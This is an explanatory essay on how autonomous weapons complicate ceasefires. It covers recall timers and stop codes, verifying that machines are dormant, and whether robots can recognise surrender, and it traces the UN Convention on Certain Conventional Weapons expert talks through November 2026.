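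Two machine forces would take hardly any prisoners from each other, so their governments would probably avoid a dispute over prisoners like the one in Korea, but they would also lose a reason to keep talking. If only one side fought with machines, it could capture enemy soldiers without having any of its own captured. The other side would have no prisoners to trade and would have to offer something else to get its soldiers back.

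### Calling the machines back

Remotely piloted machines are easy to stop because their pilots can put down the controls. Autonomous weapons are also easy to stop while they have a radio link. But they appeal to armies partly because they can work without that link, as Blanchard notes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. An army on a heavily jammed front would therefore find it hardest to recall the weapons it most wants there.

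People out of contact can also keep fighting after their side has lost. The Confederate raider *Shenandoah* burned whaling ships in the Bering Sea in late June 1865, more than two months after Lee's surrender. Its captain stopped in August, when a British ship gave him reliable news that the war was over. The last Japanese holdouts likewise stopped when someone they trusted reached them. A machine that nobody has programmed to check for such news will keep fighting until it runs out of power, ammunition or targets.

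Mines are the closest precedent, because they attack by themselves and nobody can call them back. In 1918 the United States and Britain laid about 70,000 between Orkney and Norway, and sweepers were still clearing them in the autumn of 1919. Governments have tried to solve this problem with timers. The Hague Convention of 1907 bans free-floating contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control. A 1996 protocol requires that at least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery destroy themselves within 30 days, and that no more than one in 1,000 still work after 120 days.

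A similar calculation shows what timers could do for autonomous weapons. Suppose an army launches $r$ weapons an hour, each with a timer that shuts it off after $\tau$ hours, and that a fraction $f$ of them are out of radio contact. If the army stops launching when a ceasefire begins, the number still active and out of reach $t$ hours later is

$$N(t)=rf(\tau-t).$$

In an invented example, an army launches 40 weapons an hour, each with a 24-hour timer, and one in ten is out of contact. When a ceasefire begins, 96 of the weapons out of contact are still looking for targets. After 12 hours 48 are left, and after a day there are none. With a 30-day timer, 2,880 would still be looking for targets when the ceasefire began. One remedy is to start the ceasefire one timer's length after the last launch. That is easy with a one-day timer, but a 30-day timer would give either side a month to change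 its mind. Timers can also fail. If one in ten did, as the landmine rule allows, about ten of the 96 weapons would still be looking for targets after the first day.

A stricter design would switch a weapon off if it went, say, an hour without renewed permission to fight. To stop the war, a government would only have to stop sending permissions. But an enemy with a good jammer could then disarm the whole force, and the army would lose the advantage it wanted from autonomy. Armies at war will probably prefer weapons that keep fighting by default.

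The stop signal is also a risk, because an enemy who learned the code could switch off an army just before attacking it. The army's owner will therefore share the code with very few people, which makes it more likely that an attack on the leadership will kill everyone who has it. After Hitler's suicide in 1945, the Allies could deal with Admiral Dönitz because German officers accepted him as the successor, but a robot army would stop only for a successor who had the code.

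### Checking that they have stopped

An idle robot looks much like one waiting in ambush. Both armies in Ukraine already land attack drones beside roads to wait for passing vehicles. Blank and Richemond-Barak describe a similar problem with terrorist groups, whose silence may mean that they are defeated or only lying low.

In May 1945 the Allies had to stop German submarines, which were also hard to see and reach. They ordered the crews at sea to surface, radio their positions and fly a black flag on the way to port. Most complied, although one submarine, U-977, turned up in Argentina in August. Negotiators could require something similar of robots, such as driving to a collection point or broadcasting their identity, and agree that either side may destroy any machine that does neither. Such a rule would destroy only equipment, whereas the same rule for soldiers would kill men who had not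 heard that the fighting was over.

Monitors could also put machines under lock. After Nepal's civil war ended in 2006, the Maoist fighters stored their guns in containers and kept the keys, while the United Nations watched with cameras and alarms. The fighters could have taken the guns back, but not secretly. The same arrangement might work better for robots than for rifles, because monitors could insist on storing the batteries in another town, and they would not need to understand the software of a machine without power. If the robots keep their batteries, perhaps to guard a border, monitors have to trust that the robots' instructions have changed, and the owner could change them back by radio in minutes.

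Locking up the declared machines does not help much if a government has hidden others. From 2014 to 2022 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe monitored the ceasefire in eastern Ukraine and looked for heavy guns that should have left the front. Armed groups turned its patrols away and jammed its drones. Small attack drones are much easier to hide than howitzers, and a country with many small workshops may not know exactly how many drones it has. Armed ground robots should be easier to find while in use, because crews have to visit them. The Ukrainian robot that guarded a road junction for 45 days needed servicing every two days, but a dormant machine could go much longer without a visit.

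### Can a robot recognise surrender?

The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. It also forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

Sparrow grants that a robot may learn to recognise a tank or a man with a rifle. He thinks surrender is harder to recognise, partly because the robot has to see what the man is doing, perhaps through smoke or at night, and partly because the signals vary. A tank crew typically turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the vehicle, while a submarine surfaces and flies a white flag. Whatever the signal, the soldier intends to stop fighting and to make that so clear to the enemy that nobody could reasonably miss it.

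Some soldiers also pretend to surrender. If a robot spared everyone with raised hands, troops could raise theirs whenever it appeared and pick up their rifles once it had gone. If it treated later surrenders as fake after one such trick, it would kill people who were really surrendering.

How reliable a robot needs to be depends on the standard. It could have to match what soldiers actually do in battle, which is the standard Arkin defends, or what soldiers do when they make every reasonable effort, or it could have to be nearly perfect. Sparrow does not choose between them, but he thought in 2015 that even the lowest might be out of reach for years in some kinds of fighting. He weighed four ways round the problem:

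| Option | Sparrow's objection |
|---|---|
| The robot asks a person's permission before every attack | This fails when the radio does or when the fight is too fast for people, and the weapon is no longer autonomous |
| The robot attacks only other machines, units that are firing, or weapons rather than people | The army loses much of the weapon's value, and a shot at a gun can still kill its crew |
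| Every unit carries a beacon that signals surrender by radio | Militias and many infantry would not have one, and soldiers who had lost theirs could not surrender |
| Armies use such robots only where surrender is rare or easy to see, as in the air or under water | This rules out many useful roles, especially against infantry in cities or jungle |

He thinks the last option is the most promising. He also distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash", such as a torpedo, from weapons on a "long leash", such as a robot that patrols a wide area for weeks. If a ship surrenders after an officer has fired a torpedo at it, its sinking is a tragedy but not a crime, because the officer had judged the target himself. The robot will attack targets that no person has looked at.

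Invented numbers show why it matters how long a weapon operates without human control. If one target in 1,000 surrenders while a missile is in flight, and the missile never detects it, 1,000 launches will hit one unit that has surrendered. If one in 20 of the units a patrolling robot meets has surrendered, and the robot misses one surrender in five, about ten of every 1,000 attacks it makes will hit units that have surrendered, even though it detects surrender far better than the missile does.

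Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that whoever launches the weapon is responsible for what it does. They add that anti-tank mines and tethered naval mines are lawful although they cannot recognise surrender either. Sparrow was unsure about weapons that operate long after launch. He could imagine an officer accepting responsibility for a small enough risk, but it still seemed wrong to him to launch a weapon that might strike months later whether or not its target had surrendered.

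Machine vision has improved enormously, so robots can now see what a soldier is doing much more reliably. Judging whether he really means to surrender is still difficult, but human soldiers get this wrong too. Arkin's point that robots need not put self-preservation first also helps, because a robot that accepts a doubtful surrender initially risks only itself, though the men it spares could later shoot at someone else. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian robots, but people were watching through the cameras, so these cases don't show whether a robot could judge a surrender on its own.

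Sparrow still worries that a robot cannot easily take prisoners. If soldiers surrender to a machine and nobody comes to collect them, he thinks they may rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Each side might then come to see every surrender to a machine as a trick. Some writers conclude that nobody can surrender to a force that cannot take prisoners into custody. Sparrow answers that sending out such a force with little human supervision might then amount to ordering that there be no survivors. Small drones have led surrendering Russians back to Ukrainian lines, but this is only a partial solution and depends on the lines being close.

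### What the Geneva talks proposed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the 1996 landmine protocol. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts the text on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) came close to several of the remedies for the recall problem. It advised states to limit how long a weapon operates, how large an area it covers, and how many attacks it makes by itself. It also advised them to make sure that they can switch such weapons off in time "and/or" that the weapons destroy or disable themselves. Because of the "and/or", a weapon with a 30-day timer and no radio link would satisfy the wording but could still break a ceasefire for a month. The draft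 never mentioned surrender, although it required states to follow the laws of war, which protect people who surrender. It also advised states to restrict these weapons to "military objects". Read literally, that would keep them from targeting individual soldiers, much as in Sparrow's second option.

The UN expert group adopted a later version of its text by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that week's talks, the chair says he deleted one paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things. The South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 complained in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that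 the text had lost wording on human control and protection. Human Rights Watch concluded in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The new definition could complicate recall and inspection. It covers any combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can find and attack a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator's intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that in a network of sensors and weapons, a different sensor may find the target each time and a different weapon may attack it. It may then be impossible to say in advance which parts make up the weapon. A ceasefire that required each side to switch off its autonomous weapons would need a more exact list of what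 to switch off.

On 21 November 2026 the convention's review conference failed to authorise treaty negotiations. It instead told the experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, blames Russia alone for the failure.

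In early December 2026, no treaty on autonomous weapons required a time limit or an off switch. According to Blanchard, some policymakers think non-binding declarations are still worth having because they can influence how states behave. Two governments at war could also write their own rules into a ceasefire, but only for weapons they can still reach. Timers have to be installed before the war starts, and under the consensus rule the United States or Russia could again block a treaty that required them.
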